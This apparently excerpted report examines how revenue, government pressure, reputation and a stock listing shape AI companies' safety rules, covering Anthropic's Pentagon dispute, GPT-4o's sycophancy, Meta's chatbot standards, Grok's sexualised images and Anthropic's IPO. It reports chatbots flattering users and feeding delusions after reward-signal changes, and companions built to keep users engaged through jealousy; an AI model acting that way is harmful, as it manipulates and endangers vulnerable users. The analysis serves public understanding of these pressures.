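| July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years | Maximum value of the Pentagon agreement |
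| Before the start of 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | Anthropic's forecast of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026 |
| March 2026 | More than $180 million | Value of three nearly completed deals that collapsed |
| March 2026 | Hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars | The finance chief's estimate of revenue Anthropic could lose in 2026 |
| April to September 2026 | About $28.4 billion | Anthropic's total revenue |

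Anthropic also expected the public sector to bring in billions of dollars a year within five years. It made these forecasts before the government acted, so they are a better guide than later events to what its managers thought they might lose. The forecasts don't include private customers, whose reaction was harder to predict.

Within days, more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures. Three government contractors ended their contracts or received government instructions to do so. Other customers asked to shorten or reduce their contracts, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

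The finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave such a wide range because the loss depended on how broadly customers interpreted the government's orders. Anthropic had a reason to make the danger look large because it was asking a judge for urgent protection. But Rao gave his estimate under oath, and the government could have challenged the claims about specific collapsed deals.

Anthropic still says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The appeals court was sceptical that the label had damaged the company's reputation and noted reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But the exclusion could have hurt Anthropic while its valuation rose. The company was growing so fast that its revenue could more than double in the second quarter even if the dispute cost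 it $1 billion.

The publicity also helped Anthropic. At the end of February, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and some ChatGPT users said they were switching in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Claude had already been gaining users since Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, so the dispute doesn't explain the whole increase. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, so new consumers matter less to it. It overtook OpenAI in business customers in April, but better models and demand for coding tools could account for that.

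### What did OpenAI and Google agree to?

OpenAI and Google had both loosened their military rules before this dispute. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules that would allow some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools.

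Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It made the promise after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, which Google decided not to renew. In February 2025 it dropped the promise, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

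By mid-2025, each company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, as did xAI. OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work on the night of 27 February 2026, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also published limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and said it would run the models in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI announced a clause with stricter limits on surveillance.

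Google reached its own agreement on classified work in April, according to press reports. Google has not published the text, so its row in the table is less certain than the others.

| | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's demand | Not allowed | Not allowed if no human takes part in choosing and attacking targets |
| OpenAI's agreement, as revised in March | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | The model may not direct weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
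| Google's agreement, as reported | The model is not intended for this | The model is not intended for this without appropriate human oversight, but Google can't veto lawful military decisions |

OpenAI's revised surveillance clause is close to what Anthropic wanted. Its weapons clause is weaker because it relies on Pentagon policy, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not weaken the clause by changing its policy later. But the clause still allows anything the policy allowed at that time.

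It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's surveillance clause after rejecting Anthropic's. It may have preferred limits based on existing law, or trusted OpenAI's leaders more. If it mainly wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly, as Lin found, the wording may not have mattered much.

Employees at Google and OpenAI objected. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 100 Google workers asked for limits on the military's use of Gemini similar to Anthropic's. Hundreds later urged Google's chief executive to refuse classified work. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, and employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

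### Why did Anthropic refuse?

There is evidence that Anthropic acted on principle. Its military contracts had contained both limits since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, long before the public argument could have won the company new customers. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions, which suggests that it cared particularly about these two, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said under oath that removing the two limits would undercut the company's "core identity". He is an interested party describing his own company's motives, but his statement matches what Anthropic did.

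The principle was narrower than some of its supporters assumed. Anthropic was willing to support partly autonomous weapons and surveillance of foreigners, and in Michael's account it would have considered exceptions to the two limits. That same week, it dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development in some circumstances. A company can sincerely hold one principle while compromising on others, so the refusal is evidence about these two limits but not about Anthropic's safety policies in general.

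Anthropic might instead have wanted to protect its brand. It sells itself as the careful AI company, so it had more to lose than xAI from giving way in public. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations, and the refusal did attract new users. But to refuse for that reason, its managers would have had to expect a large benefit in advance. Suppose they saw a 30% chance that the government would carry out its threats, costing the company $2 billion in revenue, and otherwise expected to lose $300 million in government sales. Their expected loss would have been $810 million (0.3 × $2 billion + 0.7 × $300 million), or almost 18% of the previous year's revenue. To accept that loss for the sake of the brand, they would have needed to be very confident that customers would reward them. Such confidence seems risky, given that more than 100 enterprise customers were worried.

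Brand value explains Anthropic's public statements better than it explains the refusal itself. The company could have turned down the Pentagon's terms privately and left, without an essay, interviews or a published statement. By arguing in public, it may have hoped to gain customers, win political support or pressure the Pentagon to compromise.

Anthropic was probably also concerned about losing staff, since some researchers had chosen the company for its safety commitments. But there is little public evidence of what they would have done if it had given in, and OpenAI and Google signed despite opposition from their own employees. In a leaked March memo to staff, Amodei claimed that OpenAI had been trying to placate its employees while Anthropic wanted to prevent abuses. He later apologised for the memo's tone, and he had an obvious interest in contrasting his company with its main rival.

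Anthropic may also have misjudged the government. No American company had ever received the label, the two threats contradicted each other, and by Anthropic's account the negotiations had been friendly. Its managers could reasonably have expected to lose only one contract. This explanation best fits the autumn of 2025, when the company first took its position. By 26 February, Hegseth had told Amodei exactly what he planned to do, and Amodei described the threats in his statement. Amodei may still have doubted that Hegseth would carry them out.

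Misjudgement also can't explain why Anthropic kept the limits after it learned their consequences. It weakened its data-retention rule within three months when business customers objected, but in November 2026 the Pentagon was still complaining that the company would not accept its terms. By then, Anthropic had less reason to give in, because it had already lost the military's business, was fighting in court and had built much of its public reputation on the refusal. Anthropic now warns investors about political backlash in its S-1, so its managers can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

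Principle best explains why Anthropic kept these two limits when it was willing to drop the others. The sales explanation is weak if it covers only government sales, because Anthropic gave up revenue it had forecast. A broader version that includes reputation and recruitment is more plausible, but it needs evidence that Anthropic expected those benefits to exceed its losses.

### Do the same explanations work for OpenAI and Google?

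Altman argued that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how the military uses AI. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made a similar argument. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and if the few companies with the best models all imposed the same limits, they could prevent the military from doing something that voters and Congress supported. But one company that refuses to sell doesn't override an elected government, which can buy from another. Lin noted that everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could choose a supplier with looser terms. The argument is also weaker where the law is out of date, as Amodei said it was on surveillance.

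OpenAI's contract fits this principle only partly. If the company believed that government alone should set the limits, it had no need to negotiate limits beyond those in the law. It apparently thought that some private limits were legitimate as long as the government agreed to them, which is close to Anthropic's view.

Agreeing also made commercial sense. OpenAI gained a customer that its rival had just lost and avoided the same treatment. A company that believed in deferring to elected governments and one that cared only about revenue would both have signed, so we can't infer OpenAI's motive from the agreement. We would learn more if OpenAI deferred to a government when doing so cost it money, for example by supporting a law that restricted its most profitable product.

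Direct revenue from the Pentagon mattered even less to these companies than to Anthropic. At their maximum value, the 2025 agreements would equal less than 1% of annual revenue for OpenAI and about 0.03% for Google's parent company. Google had more to lose in its other government business, because it shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies. Fear of retaliation could have influenced Google more than the value of any AI contract, especially since it signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

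Staff opposition had some effect at OpenAI, which tightened its surveillance clause after employees and users complained. The company seems to have misjudged how people would react to the first version. The episode supports the dependence claim and shows that pressure from outside the sales department can make a rule stricter.

In 2018, protests by Google employees helped end a Pentagon contract and win a public promise about weapons. In 2026, Google signed a Pentagon deal despite similar protests. Its leaders may have changed their minds because of the war in Ukraine and competition with China, as their 2025 emphasis on national security suggests. But Google also faced more competition for government cloud and AI contracts than in 2018, and its employees had less power to stop a deal, so commercial incentives could also explain the reversal.

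The government's response to Anthropic makes later agreements harder to interpret. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials who fear that the designation will discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all. Since March 2026, any company negotiating with the Pentagon has known that insisting on a restriction could endanger its other business too. A developer that now accepts every lawful use may agree with the government, want the revenue or be afraid to refuse.

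## How do reputation and consumer engagement shape chatbot rules?

A company that runs a consumer chatbot can learn within days whether a change brings people back, but it may need months to learn whether the change harmed anyone. Its rules can therefore drift towards whatever keeps people using the product, even if nobody decides to put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all changed a chatbot's rules or behaviour after a public scandal in 2025 or early 2026, although some of their own staff had already raised concerns. Fear for their reputation explains the timing of these changes well, but it explains less about precautions that companies took before anyone outside had complained.

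### Why is engagement easier to see than harm?

Engagement means how often and for how long people use a product. OpenAI's researchers once cared mainly about whether a demonstration impressed people. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to count ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users, a decision that was controversial among the staff. By April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

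More engagement doesn't always mean more money. A subscriber who talks to ChatGPT all night costs more to serve than one who asks a single question. But regular users of the free version may eventually subscribe, and a growing audience helps a company raise capital. Advertising ties revenue more directly to the time users spend chatting. Business customers give companies less reason to prolong conversations, because a bank that pays for each request doesn't want its staff to chat longer than necessary.

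Companies often try out a change with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version while others keep the old one. These tests can detect small changes in engagement but are nearly useless for detecting rare harms. Suppose 50,000 people try a new chatbot for a week and 51% of them return each day, compared with 50% of a similar group using the old one. That difference is probably too large to be chance. Suppose the new version also causes a mental health crisis in one user in 10,000 each year. The company should expect about 0.1 crises during the test (50,000 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 52), so it will probably see none. If 500 million people then used the new version for a year, it would cause about 50,000 crises.

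Even 50,000 cases would be hard to attribute to chatbots, because many people have such crises for other reasons. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but nobody knows how many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

Some earlier evidence suggested that heavy use could be a bad sign. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied another 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. But a company that treats heavy use as success could be counting some of its most troubled users as satisfied.

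### Why did OpenAI release a version of ChatGPT that flattered people?

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers with "reward signals" and adjusting the model to produce more high-scoring answers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement.

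Researchers already knew about the danger of sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured convincing flattery over more accurate answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also had a rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

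The update looked good in most of OpenAI's tests. Engineers had made many versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In an A/B test of these, users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the safety tests that could block a release covered mostly harm caused by malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

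The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. One member said it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it. But OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague, because a specific one would mean its managers knew what they were risking.

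Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names the person who approved it. OpenAI says it had to choose between the testers' subjective doubts and the positive results, and launched because users had liked the model. That is fairly good evidence for the dependence claim, since a bad A/B result would presumably have stopped the release. It is weaker evidence of a commercial motive, because an engineer who sees that people prefer a new model can honestly believe it is better for them.

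OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained that it praised absurd ideas. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model.

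The earlier version, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the version that had embarrassed it, but it kept GG, whose sycophancy was less obvious, because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Their reporting doesn't show how many of these crises GG caused.

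OpenAI's reliance on complaints may partly explain this. People complained about HH because they found it irritating, but a user who believes a chatbot when it tells him he has made a great discovery has no reason to complain. In March, users like this had written to Altman about their incredible conversations, and he had asked his staff to look into it.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusions more. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again.

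The October decision is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the April one, because by then the company knew that a warmer chatbot could be dangerous. It moved towards what users wanted when it saw that caution was slowing its growth. But it made some changes rather than simply returning to the old behaviour. Users could now choose among several personalities, and OpenAI said an update that month had made the model better at recognising people in distress.

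### Did Meta's leaders know what their chatbots could say to children?

Meta's internal chatbot rules for staff and contractors, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. They allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The document stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried Reuters' findings.

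Reuters asked Meta about the document in early August 2025 and published its report on 14 August. Meta removed the passages on romance with children after it received the questions. Its spokesman called them erroneous and said they contradicted the company's actual policies, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, including one that let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

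So many departments had approved the document that a simple mistake seems unlikely, although people do sign long documents without reading every example. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes messages from 2024 that were made public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. They show that Meta's leaders had at least discussed the general problem. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI team's leaders had refused and said the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's.

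The messages are less damning about Zuckerberg than New Mexico's lawyers suggest. He wrote none of those in the filing. In one, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and agreed that adults should not have underage romantic companions. According to a summary of a February meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public message about choice and non-censorship. Meta accused the state of being selective in its choice of documents.

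None of the messages that Reuters quotes mentions revenue or time spent with the chatbots. Zuckerberg may have wanted people to use them more, or he may have disliked restrictions on principle, and his control of Meta's votes would let him act on either motive. The filing shows that a senior executive foresaw the damage to Meta's reputation, but his warning did not change the approach. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked whether the company wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

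In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. Meta's standards still contained passages permitting romantic conversations with children four months later, when Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial was due to start, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version.

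### Did the Grok scandal cost xAI any users?

At xAI, the link between engagement and looser rules is easier to see. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk spent much of his time at the company from May 2025 and promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting. In the same period, xAI stopped telling staff to skip sexual material when they trained Grok. It also released companion characters instructed to keep users talking, for example by acting jealous. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that assesses children's technology, found that these companions rewarded repeated use with relationship levels and sent notifications to continue sexual scenarios.

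Safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. By June 2025, a post about Grok undressing women in photographs had received more than 27 million views. For most of that year, xAI had only two or three people working on preventing major harms. In December it built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account use them.

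The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. On 9 January, xAI limited image tools on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) points out that people could still use them without paying in the separate Grok app. Critics accused the company of charging for abuse instead of stopping it. On 14 January, xAI announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Reporters in Britain and the United States soon found ways to make such images anyway.

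Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests and that he knew of no naked images of minors. He also boasted about Grok's popularity. Between 1 and 19 January, daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher than in the same period of December. Musk was promoting a new model at the time, so the scandal may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not drive consumers away. Herald Business cites a report that more than half of Grok's traffic involved sexual material. That estimate comes from two former employees, but if it is roughly right, strict rules would have been expensive.

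Reputation with users therefore can't explain why xAI tightened its rules. Government pressure explains it better, because the company often restricted Grok only where it faced legal trouble. It promised to block images of real people in revealing clothing where the law bans such images, but American users could still make them in the Grok app. According to Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, the company (now called SpaceXAI) later stopped people in the UK from making pornographic images with Grok or having explicit conversations with its companions.

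Ofcom had said in January that gaps in the law prevented it from investigating images made in the separate Grok app. The company restricted the app in Britain anyway, perhaps because Ofcom was also investigating X and could penalise it. By October 2026, Ofcom still had not decided whether X had broken the law. A European Union investigation also remained open in December, when an EU ban on tools that undress people in photographs took effect (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

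### Why did OpenAI promise erotic conversations and then shelve them?

OpenAI's rules on sexual content began with Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many of Replika's users fell in love with their chatbots, and some said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI staff thought the arrangement was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

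In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. According to Futurism, this surprised many of OpenAI's staff and executives. The announcement came two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died, sued OpenAI. By late November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

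OpenAI's plan for an adult mode depended on keeping children out. The company estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, it would have misclassified about 12 million children. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be perfect, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

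A stricter system would put more adults in the children's version by mistake. Suppose OpenAI could cut the number of minors it missed from 12 million to 6 million by misclassifying another 3% of 800 million adults. That would protect 6 million more children but annoy 24 million adults, including some paying customers. Adults could prove their age to get the ordinary version back, but many people dislike giving a chatbot company their identity documents. A company that wants to grow will be tempted to accept more missed children than a child-protection agency would.

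In January 2026 OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the company's plan for an erotic mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The company still intended to go ahead. In March it put the plan on hold indefinitely after employees and investors also raised concerns. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that there was still no launch date.

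The investors may have thought that lawsuits and scandals would cost more than erotic conversations would earn, although critics usually expect investors to push a company towards risk. OpenAI had other reasons to stop. It was struggling to train models to produce material they had previously avoided, and it wanted to concentrate on its main products. It closed its video app, Sora, in the same week. A company that cared only about profit could easily have made the same choice.

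On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 with stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content. It is also not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT safer but leaves the harmful features on for adults because those features are profitable. That goes too far, since adults can reasonably want to discuss subjects that a 13-year-old shouldn't. His argument is stronger for features such as expressions of affection, which could make a lonely adult dependent too. To test it, we would need to know whether OpenAI tried these limits on adults and abandoned them because people used ChatGPT less.

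In October, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT's teen version an "unacceptable risk". Over a week, its testers used accounts registered to adults to send 982 messages suggesting they were teenagers, some of which stated outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged these ages but never switched the accounts to the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. OpenAI's system also considers how long an account has existed and how its owner uses it, so it may work better on real accounts than on test accounts. Still, it should not be hard to act on a user's statement that he is 13.

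The same month, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. On 16 November the company announced a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse and began suspending users for 24 hours if they tried to create such material. The lawsuits may have influenced the timing, but work on the tool probably began before the states sued, because OpenAI had developed it with a national child-protection centre and tested it with partners.

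### What does reputation explain?

In all three scandals, the company responded much faster to public exposure than to its own staff.

| | Concerns inside the company | Public exposure | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Testers' doubts before the release in April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | Two days later |
| Meta's chatbot standards | Objections to romantic chatbots from January 2024 | *Wall Street Journal* report in April 2025; Reuters' questions in August | About four months after the first report, but within two weeks of the questions |
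| Grok's sexualised images | Repeated warnings before the scandal | Viral post in June 2025; flood of images from 29 December | About seven months after the post; 11 days after the flood began |

Exposure also gives a company information, so a quick correction doesn't prove that it cares only about its image. That weekend, millions of people found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. Meta's standards are better evidence that reputation matters, because Reuters told Meta nothing new about the contents of its own document, and the only change was that other people were about to read it.

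The first corrections also tended to cover only what outsiders had noticed. Meta removed the passages about children but left others that Reuters had questioned. xAI restricted image tools on X, where the results were public, before it restricted the app. Companies often deal with the most urgent problem first, which could explain some of this. But a company that fixes only what critics point out will probably leave similar faults elsewhere, and staff who see no further complaints may come to accept them.

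Reputation is a weaker explanation for precautions that companies took before any scandal. Anthropic built its test for sycophancy in 2022, when it had no public chatbot that could damage its reputation. Before OpenAI banned adult content in 2021, people debated the risks to vulnerable users and adults' freedom, as far as former employees have described it. OpenAI also wrote its rule against flattery before GPT-4o began flattering users, although the company didn't test whether its models followed the rule until a scandal forced it to.

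Reputation can explain precautions taken before any scandal, since companies sometimes expect one or want customers to think of them as careful. But this explanation is hard to test unless somebody wrote the expectation down. Clegg did so in an email, and Meta went ahead anyway. A company can therefore foresee damage to its reputation and still not act on it, perhaps because the damage is uncertain and distant while the new product is ready to launch.

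The public record also makes companies look more reactive than they are. A successful precaution leaves no incident to report, and a company may not want to publicize a danger it has just removed. Suppose a company tightens 100 rules, 20 in response to scandals and 80 quietly beforehand. If outsiders learn about all 20 of the scandal-driven changes but only 4 of the others, they will conclude that scandals caused 83% of the changes (20 of 24), when the true figure is 20%.

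Harmful rules can stay hidden in the same way. Outsiders know about Meta's standards because Reuters obtained a copy, and they know about the employees' objections because a state sued. Other companies may have rejected similar rules early on, or may still have them.

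## What does a stock-market listing change?

When a company lists on a stock market, the public can trade its shares every day, and the company must give investors accurate information. Research on listed companies suggests that managers sometimes neglect safety to meet investors' forecasts. Anthropic went public in November 2026, but its founders kept a majority of shareholder votes, so ordinary shareholders can't force it to relax a safety policy. Those shareholders and the company's trustees would also find it hard to stop the founders from relaxing one.

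### How could a listing affect a safety policy?

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its business and its risks in a registration statement, and then normally publishes results every quarter. Buyers can sue if the statement is false or leaves out something important, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This should make a developer more careful about what it tells the public. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who thinks the incentive to be open could be as powerful as the safeguards in Anthropic's own structure.

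Liability also discourages precise promises. If a developer tells investors that it will test every new model for 90 days and then releases one after 60, shareholders can cite the promise in court if a scandal lowers the share price. The company's lawyers would therefore prefer a vague promise to test models carefully, because nobody can check whether it was kept.

Quarterly results can make a short delay look expensive. Suppose investors expect a developer worth $1.5 trillion to report revenue of $20 billion for April to June. In May its safety team asks for four more weeks of tests, which would move $1 billion of sales into July. If customers wait, the company loses very little. But it would report only $19 billion, and investors who can't tell a careful delay from weak demand might sell until the company is worth 8% less, a fall of $120 billion. A private company could explain the delay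 to a few large investors in confidence.

Employees who own shares would lose money too. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about mid-May 2027, though The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. A researcher with $5 million in shares who argued for a delay in April could lose $400,000 as a result, just before she was free to sell. Once she has sold, however, she can more easily afford to resign over a safety decision.

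Shareholders might also replace the board, or sell the company to someone with looser rules. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Activist investors can influence a company more cheaply, by buying a small stake and campaigning for changes.

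### How did Anthropic reach the stock market?

By December 2025 Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare for a possible listing. It had not decided whether to list, but its spokesperson said companies of its size commonly operate as if they were already public, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. On 1 June 2026 the company filed a draft S-1 confidentially, so that the Securities and Exchange Commission could review it before rivals and customers read it. It published the S-1 on 26 October.

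Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it sell about 980 million at $83, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that it may still have to issue, for example to employees. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion, Hindustan Times reports. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a legal duty to the public. If they did, demand from other buyers made up for it. Those buyers may have approved of the duty or not expected it to cost them much.

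The listing gave Anthropic more organisational slack, at least for a while. It received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds from the public offering, because existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares. Together with the private sale and the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September, this made about $237 billion. Its contracts, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure, required it to pay $69.8 billion over the following year, so it could afford to delay a model by several months.

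But those contracts commit Anthropic to spending $895.4 billion in total, which leaves about $660 billion for it to earn or raise later. A company still has to pay for its data centres even if shareholders can't dismiss its chief executive. The contracts, many of which Anthropic signed while it was still private, may therefore put more commercial pressure on its safety policies than its new shareholders do.

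### What can a prospectus reveal about motive?

Companies write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If Anthropic warns that a safety delay could reduce its revenue, and one does, investors will struggle to argue that it misled them. Leaving out a risk can be very expensive and adding an unlikely one takes only a few lines, so lawyers tend to include almost anything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

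These warnings are reasonable evidence of what managers know. After publishing them, Anthropic can't plausibly claim that nobody had thought of the danger. But the warnings are weak evidence of the company's motives, because a developer that cared only about profit would also warn investors that its safety policies might cost money.

Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft of the prospectus for Reuters in September, report that Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear. In the same document, Anthropic said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. The first statement could mean that the company pays for safety without expecting a profit, and the second that it does expect one. Anthropic will therefore have told its investors about both possibilities.

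Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research, though that figure would have been more informative. Earlier in September, it had said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work, based on a single week in July, according to Wang and Soni. One week is a small sample, and the company could choose which one to publish. If Anthropic reported this share every quarter, outsiders could see whether it fell when revenue was disappointing.

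Anthropic also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The mention of long-term interests is notable because companies usually argue that caution pays off eventually. But the warning only gives Anthropic permission to make such decisions, and it would be equally useful in court whether the company planned to make dozens of them or none.

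### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's seven founders own fairly little of the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders keep control through a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. So while all seven remain, Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need the support of at least two others.

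The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a different special share, which lets it choose directors but gives it no part of the profits. The trust's control over its fourth board seat is weaker than implied by the usual short description, that it has four of the seven seats.

| Decision | Who decides | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing three of the seven directors | The trust | Nothing, as long as it follows its own rules |
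| Electing three other directors | Shareholders | The founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| Filling the seventh seat | The trust nominates a director | A board committee, which the founders are likely to control, must agree to the appointment or removal |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust can't do it directly |
| Shareholder proposals | Shareholders | The founders have 50.1% of the votes |

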